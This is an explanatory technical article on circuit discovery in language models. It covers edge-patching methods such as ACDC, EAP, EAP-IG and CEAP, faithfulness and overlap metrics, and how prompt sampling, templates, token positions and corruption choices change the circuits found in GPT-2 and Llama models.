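# How prompt templates, token positions and corrupted inputs change the circuits found in language models

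## How does a set of prompts become a circuit?

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of fairly simple parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those parts compute. One of their main products is the circuit, a small piece of the model that still reproduces the model's behaviour on a narrow task after they disable the rest. They have published circuits for completing a sentence with the right name, picking a later year, making a verb agree with its subject, and many other tasks.

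To find a circuit, researchers write a set of prompts that elicit the behaviour, run the model on them, interfere with the model's parts and keep the parts whose disturbance changes the answer. They cannot read the circuit directly from the model's weights, so the result depends on the prompts. Other prompts for the same task can give a different circuit, and it is hard to judge whether that circuit reflects a different mechanism without knowing where the prompts enter the calculation.

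### The model as a graph

Much of the basic work uses GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, which makes exhaustive experiments practical. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information from one token's position to a later one. An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately.

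*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these components communicate, and most later work adopts its account. Every token position has its own vector, the residual stream, which starts as an embedding that encodes the token and its place in the prompt. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, which is usually called reading from the stream and writing to it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier components have added, and it does no computation of its own.

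Because it is a sum, one can take it apart again. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component i as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of earlier components. Each term in the bracket is a separate supply line into component i, and that line is an edge. A head in layer 1 has an edge to a head in layer 11 even though nine layers lie between them, since its output stays in the sum. The components and edges together form the model's computation graph, and a circuit is a subgraph of it.

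The graph is large even for a small model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. That number comes from treating each attention head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. Queries and keys determine how much weight the head gives to each earlier token, and values determine what it moves. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of components, and Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger.

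GPT-2 small has roughly 95 quadrillion complete routes from input to output. In each of its 12 layers, a route can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP block or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹² routes in total. No one can inspect them all, and most hardly matter for any one task, so circuit discovery works by pruning.

### Prompts, corrupted prompts and a metric

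A researcher first has to express the behaviour as a task, which Hanna and colleagues define as pairs of prompts and a metric. Each pair has a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that has the same form, but with some detail changed so that the model no longer gives the same answer. The metric is a single number that measures how strongly the output favours the right answer for the clean prompt.

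Clean prompts usually come from templates, which are sentences with slots to fill, such as "When [A] and [B] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". A script fills the slots with random names, places and objects, producing hundreds or thousands of prompts from a handful of templates. Three tasks recur in the literature. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to name the person who receives something. In Greater-Than, it has to complete the end year of a period so that it is later than the start year. In subject-verb agreement, it has to choose a singular or plural verb. The table gives one prompt for each task, with GPT-2 small's average scores on clean and corrupted prompts, which Hanna and colleagues measured.

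| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Metric | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | the second "John" becomes "Sally" | logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 3.80 | 0.03 |
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | "1741" becomes "1701" | probability of 42 to 99 minus probability of 00 to 41 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
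| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "keys" becomes "key" | probability of verbs that agree with "keys" minus probability of those that do not | 0.16 | −0.16 |

A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a token before it converts these scores into probabilities. Logit differences suit tasks with one right and one wrong answer. When a task has many right answers, as when several years would be correct, Hanna and colleagues add up probabilities instead, because raw logits have no common scale for adding them.

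The last two columns show two kinds of corruption. In IOI, the corrupted prompt mentions three people once each, which removes the information that identified the right answer. No answer is then correct, and the metric falls to about zero. The corrupted prompts in the other two tasks replace the original information with information that favours the opposite answer, so the metric turns negative.

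*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes one more decision to make before any experiment starts, which is the granularity of the graph. The nodes can be heads and MLP blocks or single neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position. Most automated work settles for heads and MLP blocks without positions, largely because finer graphs take more compute.

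### Patching one edge

The basic experiment is patching. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt x′ and stores what every component produced. Then the model runs on the clean prompt x, except that one edge e carries its stored value from the corrupted run. Everything downstream recomputes with that one foreign input. The edge score is the resulting change in the metric M:

S(e, x, x′) = M(x, with e taken from x′) − M(x)

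Suppose the logit difference between Mary and John is 3.8 on the clean prompt and 2.9 after the swap. The edge's score is then −0.9, which means it was supporting the right answer. A positive score means the edge was working against the right answer. Some studies do the reverse, restoring a clean value in a corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first method as testing whether a component is necessary and the second as testing whether it is sufficient.

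The score is a function of the edge, the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, so an edge has an importance only for a given pair of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) starts its analysis from this point.

### The IOI circuit of 2022

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) patched by hand to find the best-known circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete IOI sentences. They wrote 15 templates, each in two versions that differ in which name comes first, and filled them with one-token names, places and objects so that positions would line up. They labelled the tokens in each sentence by role. IO is the indirect object (Mary), S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject (John), S1+1 is the token right after S1, and END is the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

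They then worked backwards from the output. At each step they replaced one head's contribution, along particular routes only, with its value from a sentence that had three unrelated names. They looked for the heads whose replacement changed the logit difference most, then for the earlier heads that fed into those. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and includes 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

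In rough outline, two Previous Token Heads copy information about John from S1 to S1+1. At S2, three Duplicate Token Heads attend to S1, meaning they give it much of their weight, and four Induction Heads attend to S1+1. Both classes write a signal into the stream at S2 that the name has occurred before, and where. Four S-Inhibition Heads carry this signal from S2 to END, where it lowers the weight that three Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and head) give to John. These heads therefore attend to Mary and copy her name to the output.

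The circuit also includes two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the correct name's logit, and eight Backup Name Mover Heads. The backup heads do little in normal operation but take over copying the name when researchers knock out the regular Name Movers, and that knockout lowers the logit difference by only 5%.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it, at every position, with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. They left the MLP blocks alone, so the circuit describes only attention heads. It also failed their test of completeness, because they found sets of heads whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the full model differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the full model's original logit difference.

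### Scoring every edge

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time, and since 2023 several methods have automated it. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), mechanises the backward trace. It starts with the whole graph and visits components from the output towards the input. At each component it tries out the removal of every incoming edge in turn, where removal means that the edge carries its value from the corrupted run. The criterion is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence D, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two agree. With G for the full model and H for what remains of the graph so far, ACDC removes edge e for good if

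D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where D is an average over all prompts and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. On Greater-Than, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

The threshold strongly affects which circuit is found. On IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 recovered nine heads, all of them in Wang and colleagues' circuit. A run with τ = 0.00398 kept 443 of the 32,923 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version of the graph and included some heads that the 2022 work had not documented. The order in which the algorithm tests edges can also matter, because it tests each edge on a graph it has already pruned. If two edges carry the same information, the algorithm removes the first one it tests, because the other still carries that information, and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues saw order affect the result in one of their tasks.

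ACDC is also slow, since every edge needs at least one run of the model over the data. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiment with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the metric as if it were a straight line around the clean run. For an edge from component u to component v the estimate is

S(e, x, x′) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM(x)

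Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u in the clean and corrupted runs. The gradient ∇ᵥM(x) gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the input of v. The predicted change in the metric is the sum of the actual change in each number times its rate. Scoring all edges for a pair of prompts takes one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass to compute gradients. Exact patching of GPT-2 small would take 32,491 patched runs per pair, or more than 32 million for a dataset of 1,000 pairs.

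The estimate is rough. On a task where a small model completes a Python function's documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak fit between estimated and exact scores (R² = 0.27). EAP still matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, which suggests that a ranking of edges can be useful even when it is approximate.

Its typical failure is a flat spot. If the metric happens not to react to tiny changes around the clean run, the gradient is close to zero and so is the score, even when the full swap would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues' remedy is EAP-IG, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, from nearly corrupted to fully clean, take the gradient at each step, and use the average:

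S(e, x, x′) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

In this formula, x and x′ are the embedded prompts. With m = 1, it reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP but still very fast.

On subject-verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and its circuits failed to reproduce the behaviour at all until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this problem. Its scores correlate above 0.8 with those from exact patching on all six tasks tested, though its advantage in ranking edges is limited to the top few dozen, which determine whether a small circuit works. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that this version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a shared benchmark for such methods.

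### Averaging, selecting, testing

EAP and EAP-IG yield one score per edge for every pair of prompts. To get one circuit, researchers average over the n pairs in the dataset:

S̄(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ S(e, xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

Méloux and colleagues treat this as ordinary statistics, in which the average over a sample estimates the average over all the prompts one might have written. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that averaging relies on the assumption that the model performs the same computation on every prompt. The standard workflow has no step for checking this assumption.

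The average scores determine which edges stay in the circuit. The simplest rule keeps the n edges with the largest absolute scores. Using absolute values keeps edges that work against the right answer, like those of the Negative Name Movers, because they are also part of what the model does. This rule can leave components in the circuit that have no input or no output there, so Hanna and colleagues instead build the circuit outwards from the logits, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into something already included. How many edges to keep is a matter of judgement. Rai and colleagues say researchers generally choose the smallest set that reaches a target, usually at least 80% of the model's performance, on prompts held back for testing.

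Reaching the target is a question of faithfulness. The researcher runs the model on clean prompts, lets the edges in the circuit carry their current values, and overwrites all others with values from the corrupted run. (Other studies overwrite them with zeros or averages, which can change the verdict.) If m is the average metric under this treatment, b the full model's average on clean prompts and b′ its average on corrupted ones, then

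faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model running on corrupted prompts. With the IOI figures from the table, a circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.2 has a faithfulness of (3.2 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or 0.84. Values can fall outside this range. For example, a circuit that leaves out the edges working against the right answer can score above 1.

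Comparing two circuits calls for a different number. The Jaccard index divides the edges they share by the edges found in either:

J(C₁, C₂) = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. The index counts every edge equally, regardless of how much the edge affects the model's answer. It is also symmetric, whereas faithfulness need not be. Circuit 1 may be faithful on the prompts used to find circuit 2 even if circuit 2 is not faithful on the prompts used to find circuit 1.

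### An invented example

Take a model with only three edges that matter, A, B and C, and a dataset of two prompts from two different templates. Patching gives these scores, in units of logit difference:

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| C | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0.0 |

If the rule is to keep every edge whose average effect is at least 0.55 in absolute value, only A is kept. B has the largest effect on prompt 1 but none on prompt 2, so its average is too low, though a cut-off of 0.45 would include it. C is excluded at any cut-off above zero because corrupting it shifts the answer by 0.9 in opposite directions on the two prompts, which makes its average zero. If the researcher had averaged the absolute values of the effects instead, C would have had the highest average, 0.9, and the circuit at 0.55 would be A and C.

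The circuit depends on the mix of prompts as much as on the rule. If the first template supplied three prompts for every one from the second, and the scores stayed the same, the average score for B would be −0.75 and the circuit would be A and B. Discovery on prompt 1 alone gives A, B and C, and discovery on prompt 2 alone gives A and C. These two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.67, although they come from the same model.

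Faithfulness may not reveal this problem. If we test the circuit of A and B on the original two prompts, only C is outside the circuit, and corrupting it raises the metric by 0.9 on prompt 1 and lowers it by 0.9 on prompt 2. The average doesn't change, so m equals b and faithfulness is 1, even though the circuit's metric is off by 0.9 on each prompt. Effects seldom cancel this exactly in real datasets, which have many more prompts and edges, but opposite errors still offset each other in the average.

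### Where template, position and corruption enter

Templates determine which prompts go into the average and in what proportion, and the choice of templates varies widely even for a single task. For IOI, Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from just one of them, and Bhaskar and colleagues used both that 50-prompt set and a set with 30 templates. Since the prompts held back for testing normally come from the same templates, a good test result is little evidence of how the circuit performs on sentences built in another way.

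Token position enters one step earlier, inside the score for a single prompt. The output of a component is a separate vector at each position t, so the product in the EAP formula is itself a sum:

S(e, x, x′) ≈ Σₜ (z′ᵤ,ₜ − zᵤ,ₜ) · ∇ᵥ,ₜM(x)

Effects with opposite signs at two positions can cancel here, just as edge C's did across prompts, so position-aware methods keep the terms separate. Selection then keeps or drops the edge at all positions together. Wang and colleagues had avoided this by marking roles by hand, which let them specify that a head matters at S2 or at END. When Conmy and colleagues turned the IOI circuit into a benchmark for automated methods, they wrote it as 1,041 edges between components, without positions.

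The corrupted prompt enters the score as z′ᵤ. If a component's output is the same in both runs, the difference is zero and so is the score, however heavily the model relies on that output. For example, the corrupted prompt in the version of IOI in the table above changes only one token, the second "John". GPT-2 passes information only forwards, so the two runs are identical at every earlier position. The Previous Token Heads act at one of these positions, S1+1, so their output there contributes nothing to any edge score. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names and found these heads in their circuit. The test also uses corrupted prompts, both for the values outside the circuit and for the baseline b′, so a test with the same corruption cannot reveal that these heads are missing.

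## How much does the circuit change when only the sample of prompts changes?

If a researcher finds a circuit for IOI and then reruns the same script with the same templates but different random names, places and objects, the new circuit will usually contain some different edges. So to show that a new template changes the circuit, the researcher has to show that it changes more edges than a new batch of prompts from the old template would.

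Méloux and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measured this turnover directly. In their view a circuit is a statistical estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. With a sample of n prompts, an edge e gets an average score that typically misses its average over all possible prompts by about

σ(e) / √n

where σ(e) is the standard deviation of the edge's score from one prompt to the next. Discovery builds the circuit out of thousands of these averages, so their errors carry over into it. Méloux and colleagues call the resulting changes variance. They keep the word robustness for how well a circuit survives changes in the analysis, such as another way of combining scores or noise in the interventions. A single published circuit gives no indication of either.

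### One edge, many prompts

To see how much edge scores vary before averaging, Méloux and colleagues patched the edges of GPT-2 small exactly, one input at a time, on Greater-Than and IOI. The exact scores had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) of about 0.5. An edge with an average score of −0.6 would then commonly score between −0.3 and −0.9 on a single prompt.

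For EAP scores, the coefficient of variation is often above 1. EAP's scores have a smaller standard deviation than the exact scores, but their means are smaller by an even larger factor. Some of the variation therefore comes from the approximation, and a better scoring method could remove it. The variation in the exact scores would remain, because the edge matters more on some prompts than on others.

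Averaging an edge's score over more prompts reduces the error. If the score's coefficient of variation across prompts is 0.5, the average over 100 prompts has an error of about 5%. If the coefficient is 1, the error is about 10%. With 1,000 prompts, these errors fall to roughly 1.6% and 3.2%. For edges with averages near zero, even the sign can be uncertain. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on 10 samples of the same data and found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. In Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), the share was 6.5% on multiple-choice questions.

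### How a cut-off magnifies small errors

A 5% error in an edge's score is harmless for the strongest edges, but it can change whether an edge near the cutoff is included in the circuit, because selection turns a continuous score into a yes or no.

In a hypothetical example, a rule keeps the 20 edges with the largest absolute scores, and the true average scores of the edges ranked 20th and 21st are 0.0210 and 0.0205. With 100 prompts and a coefficient of variation of 0.5, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.001, twice the gap between them. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the two edges swap places in a little over a third of samples. Using 1,000 prompts lowers this to about 13%. An edge with a score of 0.1 would stay in the circuit every time.

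Real graphs have many edges with scores close to the cut-off, so several can swap at once. Requiring the circuit to be connected can enlarge the effect. If an edge near the output drops out, the algorithm also discards the edges that fed only into it, even if their own scores have hardly changed.

### Overlap between repeated circuits

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than) in three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version). They made 100 bootstrap datasets by randomly sampling prompts from the original dataset with replacement. Each is as large as the original, but repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. They also produced new datasets with the same generator.

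The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 for the bootstrapped circuits and 0.790 for the circuits from fresh datasets. Two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges at the first value and 88% at the second. Paraphrased prompts gave 0.799, practically the same as fresh datasets. The results vary widely across models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit predicts something different from the full model. The sizes come from a single run on the original dataset.

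| Task | Model | Edges | Bootstrap: overlap | Bootstrap: error | Fresh data: overlap | Fresh data: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
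| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Many of these circuits are tiny, and some match the model poorly, largely because of the selection rule. The rule starts from the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores and adds more only until a path connects the input to the output. It doesn't require a minimum faithfulness, so a circuit can pass with seven edges even if its output differs from the model's on two thirds of the prompts.

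When circuits are small, a single differing edge changes the Jaccard index a lot. If two circuits of 20 edges differ by one edge each, the index is 19/21, or 0.90. With seven edges each it is 6/8, or 0.75, and with one edge each it can only be 0 or 1. GPT-2 small has a perfect score on agreement because the same single edge was selected every time. Without that row, the mean falls to 0.50 for the bootstrap and 0.76 for fresh data.

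High error makes the figures hard to interpret in another way. The Llama circuits for agreement overlap fairly well but are wrong on about three quarters of the prompts, so the procedure consistently finds similar circuits that do not reproduce the behaviour. When circuits fail this badly and also differ from one another, as the bootstrapped Llama circuits for IOI do, their differences are weak evidence about how the model does the task. The GPT-2 small row for IOI is more useful because the error is low. Two of its circuits share about 16 of 20 edges under the bootstrap and almost 19 of 20 on fresh data.

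The bootstrap gives surprisingly little overlap compared with fresh data, since it is meant to imitate fresh sampling and the two should produce similar spreads for datasets of equal size. Méloux and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample, but the data may be part of the reason. For IOI they used both an existing dataset from Hanna and colleagues and the generator of Wang and colleagues, and the error of the Llama circuits falls from 0.66 and 0.69 under the bootstrap to 0.15 and 0.22 on fresh data. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a drop, so the prompts probably differed. On agreement, where the errors barely change, the difference in overlap is much smaller. The fresh-data figure is more useful for judging a new template, since a researcher who writes one also has to fill it with new words.

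In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits cluster around several values. Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuit discovery may find a few distinct but stable circuits for the same task. But the circuits have about 20 edges, so a few borderline edges that appear in some circuits and not others could produce similar clusters.

### Larger circuits

Experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, which use a different algorithm, ACDC, test whether the instability disappears once circuits are large enough to perform the task. In their copying task, the model reads a series of unrelated words, then the start of the same series again, and has to supply the next word. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and repeated every extraction on three fresh sets of prompts, each with 1,050 prompts for discovery. The circuits had between 400 and 3,600 edges, and in all but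 the smallest model each recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

Even so, circuits from the same band had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.385 in the largest of their five models, which has 1.4 billion parameters. In the smallest, with 70 million, it was 0.795. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, at 0.366 and 0.763. Across the five models, changing the band lowered the index by only 0.013 to 0.032. In the largest model, nearly all of the difference between circuits from different bands also appears between repeated draws from the same band, so the overlap of 0.366 is not good evidence that the model handles rare and common words with different edges.

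### Conductance: a better-weighted score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. Recall that EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. Let a be one of the numbers an edge carries, aₖ its value after k of K steps, and gₖ the gradient of the metric with respect to a at that point. EAP-IG then gives a the score

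(a_K − a₀) · (1/K) Σₖ gₖ, for k = 0, …, K − 1

and Wu and colleagues' method, conductance-based EAP or CEAP, gives it

Σₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ) · gₖ, for k = 0, …, K − 1

The edge's score is the sum over the numbers it carries. (Both formulas measure the change from corrupted to clean, so their signs are the reverse of those in the earlier EAP-IG formula.) EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, whereas CEAP weights each gradient by how much the number changed during that step. If a barely changes while the metric is sensitive to it, and changes a lot while the metric hardly responds to it, EAP-IG will score it too high.

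Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has a property they call additive order preservation, and that the score used by EAP-IG lacks it. Suppose the output is a sum of separate branches. If patching one branch changes the output more than patching another does, the first branch must get the larger score in absolute value, and a larger score must likewise mean a larger effect. Their counterexample has two branches and an input that moves from 0 to 3. In three equal steps it looks like this:

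| Step | Branch 1 moves by | Gradient | Branch 2 moves by | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Branch 1 changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, and branch 2 changes it by 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG multiplies branch 1's total movement, 5/3, by its average gradient, 2/3, and arrives at 10/9. Branch 2 gets 3 × 1/3 = 1, so EAP-IG ranks the branches in the wrong order. (The paper's appendix gives 10/3 and 3, which are three times too large, but the order is the same.)

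The proof applies to sums, and a transformer is only partly a sum because its components apply nonlinear functions to their inputs from the residual stream. A ranking that is correct on each prompt can still vary across prompts, so the effect on variance has to be measured experimentally.

For that experiment, Wu and colleagues drew four subsamples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts for each of the same three tasks. They ran both methods with 200 steps on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, kept templates separate, and compared the six possible pairs of circuits at each circuit size. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's in many cases and about as much in others. The paper claims that CEAP can "substantially lessen resampling variance", but it plots these results without giving an average gain. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's.

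Better scoring removes some of the instability in some settings and little or none in others. It cannot remove all of it, because even exact patching gives scores that vary by about half their mean from prompt to prompt, and any cut-off will separate edges with nearly equal averages.

### Leaving out the doubtful edges

Another approach is to accept that scores are uncertain and change how edges are selected. Nikankin and colleagues compute each edge's score on 10 bootstrap samples and keep the edge only if a confidence interval around its mean score lies on one side of a threshold. Their interval is narrower than usual because they divide the standard deviation across bootstrap samples by √10, even though that standard deviation already estimates the error of the mean score. As a result, they keep more edges with uncertain scores.

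On validation data, the filter brought circuits closer to the full model's behaviour in Gemma-2 on IOI, where the average distance fell from 0.056 to 0.035. But the distance rose from 0.041 to 0.097 in GPT-2 small and from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen-2.5, so an edge with an unstable score can evidently still be important.

Work on image models suggests the same source of instability. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), circuits from repeated runs overlapped steadily more as the number of examples grew, as expected from sampling error. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that repeats discovery on 1,000 randomly thinned versions of a dataset, keeps the components that appear often enough, and leaves the rest undecided. The resulting circuits were highly stable over 40 runs with different random seeds, partly because the method doesn't decide borderline cases, which may include components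 the model uses.

### Sampling beside other choices

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) compared the effect of the prompt sample with that of six other choices in the analysis of IOI in GPT-2 small, including the metric, the ablation and the prompt format. It reduced each circuit to a coarse statement about its size and whether early, middle or late layers dominate it. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Fixing the random seed that selects the prompts lowered this rate by 0.1 percentage points, the least of the seven choices, while fixing the metric lowered it by 13.8 points.

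This result is compatible with the turnover that Méloux and colleagues found, because a statement this coarse does not change when a few edges are swapped, and because the other six choices still varied while the seed was fixed. Differences in circuit size also inflate the total. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed only about 27% of the time.

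## Does rewording a task change which components are found?

A new template may swap words that have no bearing on the answer, such as "Then" for "While", or move the words that determine the answer to another place in the sentence. Neither change alters the correct answer, but the two may affect the circuit differently. The baseline for judging either effect is how much the circuit changes between fresh batches of prompts, which was about one edge in 20 for GPT-2 small on IOI.

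### One circuit for each prompt

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts instead of averaging over them. The prompts were for one task but written in different templates. For each prompt, they scored every edge with CEAP, their conductance-based method. They set one target size for all the circuits, large enough that faithfulness was on average within 0.2 of a perfect score, and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

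For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fall into two groups. Circuits within a group share many edges, but circuits from different groups share almost none. The same split appears when Wu and colleagues compare the full ranking of edges by absolute score, so it does not depend on where they cut the ranking off. Noise in the scores of single prompts probably does not explain the split, because it would also lower the overlap within each group.

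Their appendix describes two prompts whose circuits overlap little, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". In the second, the next verb has to agree with "parent", as in "The teachers the parent likes are here". The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164 of them, a Jaccard index of 0.126. Two random selections of this size would have an index of about 0.01, so the circuits overlap more than chance would predict, but more than three quarters of the edges in each are missing from the other.

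Wu and colleagues report that circuits also depend on the template in the other two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, and in a second model, Pythia-160M, but some of this evidence is weaker. On IOI, the GPT-2 small circuits missed the faithfulness target even with 6,000 edges, almost a fifth of the graph. Greater-Than has only one sentence frame, so its "templates" apparently differ only by a digit in the start year. In GPT-2 small, most of the circuits for these templates form a continuum without clear groups.

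### Is it the wording or the number of the subject?

The agreement experiment used 15 templates, each in a singular and a plural version. In a singular version, the clean prompt might be "The teacher from the cities" and the corrupted prompt "The teachers from the cities". The plural version has the same two prompts with their roles reversed. If the two groups of circuits simply separated singular from plural prompts, the cause would be the direction of the contrast and not the template. The pair about the senators and the parent cannot settle this, because those prompts differ in number as well as in wording. (Wu and colleagues describe both as plural, but the prompts they print do not fit that description.)

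Number cannot be what separates the groups, because with the same nouns, the singular and plural versions of a template have practically the same circuit. At each step, CEAP multiplies the change in what an edge carries by the gradient of the metric. Reversing the two prompts flips the sign of every change. It also turns the metric from "singular verbs minus plural verbs" into "plural verbs minus singular verbs", which flips the sign of every gradient. The two minus signs cancel, so the edge gets the same score in both directions, apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps.

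But the templates also differ in where they place the noun that controls the verb. In six of the 15, such as "The [nouns] said the [noun]", that noun is the last word of the prompt. The clean and corrupted runs are then identical at every earlier position, and the information about number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine, more words follow the noun, so attention heads have to carry that information forward. Different edges should therefore score highly in the two groups, whatever words the templates use.

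The senators and the parent are on opposite sides of this division. Wu and colleagues attribute the groups to the templates in general and do not test the noun's position separately, but its position may well be the main cause. If so, the experiment shows that circuits change with the distance information has to travel, and it is weaker evidence about ordinary rewording.

### Do sparse models reuse one circuit?

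Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since no one can try every possible template. They also tested a possible remedy, which is to use transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Leo Gao and colleagues trained such models in 2025. These models tend to have smaller circuits for a given task, possibly because a model with few connections has to use the same ones for every template.

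To test this idea, Wu and colleagues ran CEAP on two Python tasks, using circuits that contained about 5.2% of all edges. In the quotation task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the branching task, it has to put a colon and a new line after "else" but not after "elif". The table gives the mean Jaccard index between circuits for prompts from different templates.

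| Weights that are not zero | Quotation task | Branching task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| 1.9 million | 0.320 | 0.411 |
| 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| 7.4 million | 0.307 | 0.382 |
| 14.8 million | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| ordinary dense model | 0.369 | 0.393 |

Among the sparse models, overlap rises as the number of weights falls. But only the two sparsest models have more overlap than the dense model, and only on the branching task. The sparse model closest to the dense one in overall performance has 3.7 million weights, out of a possible 110 million. Its overlap is almost the same as the dense model's on the branching task and lower on the quotation task.

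Circuits for different tasks also overlap more as models become sparser, until they overlap about as much as circuits for different templates of the quotation task. A sparse model may have fewer components available, so each one serves more purposes. That would raise the overlap between any two circuits, even if the model still handled each template in its own way. Wu and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. Forcing most activations to zero as well as most weights did not raise the overlap between templates either. In the model with 3.7 million weights, it lowered the overlap on the quotation task from 0.312 to between 0.213 and 0.257.

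### Tracing attention without a corrupted prompt

CEAP always compares a prompt with a corrupted one, so a new template can change the difference between the two prompts as well as the wording. ACC++, a method described in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), needs no corrupted prompt. It uses a single run of the model to trace why attention heads attend where they do.

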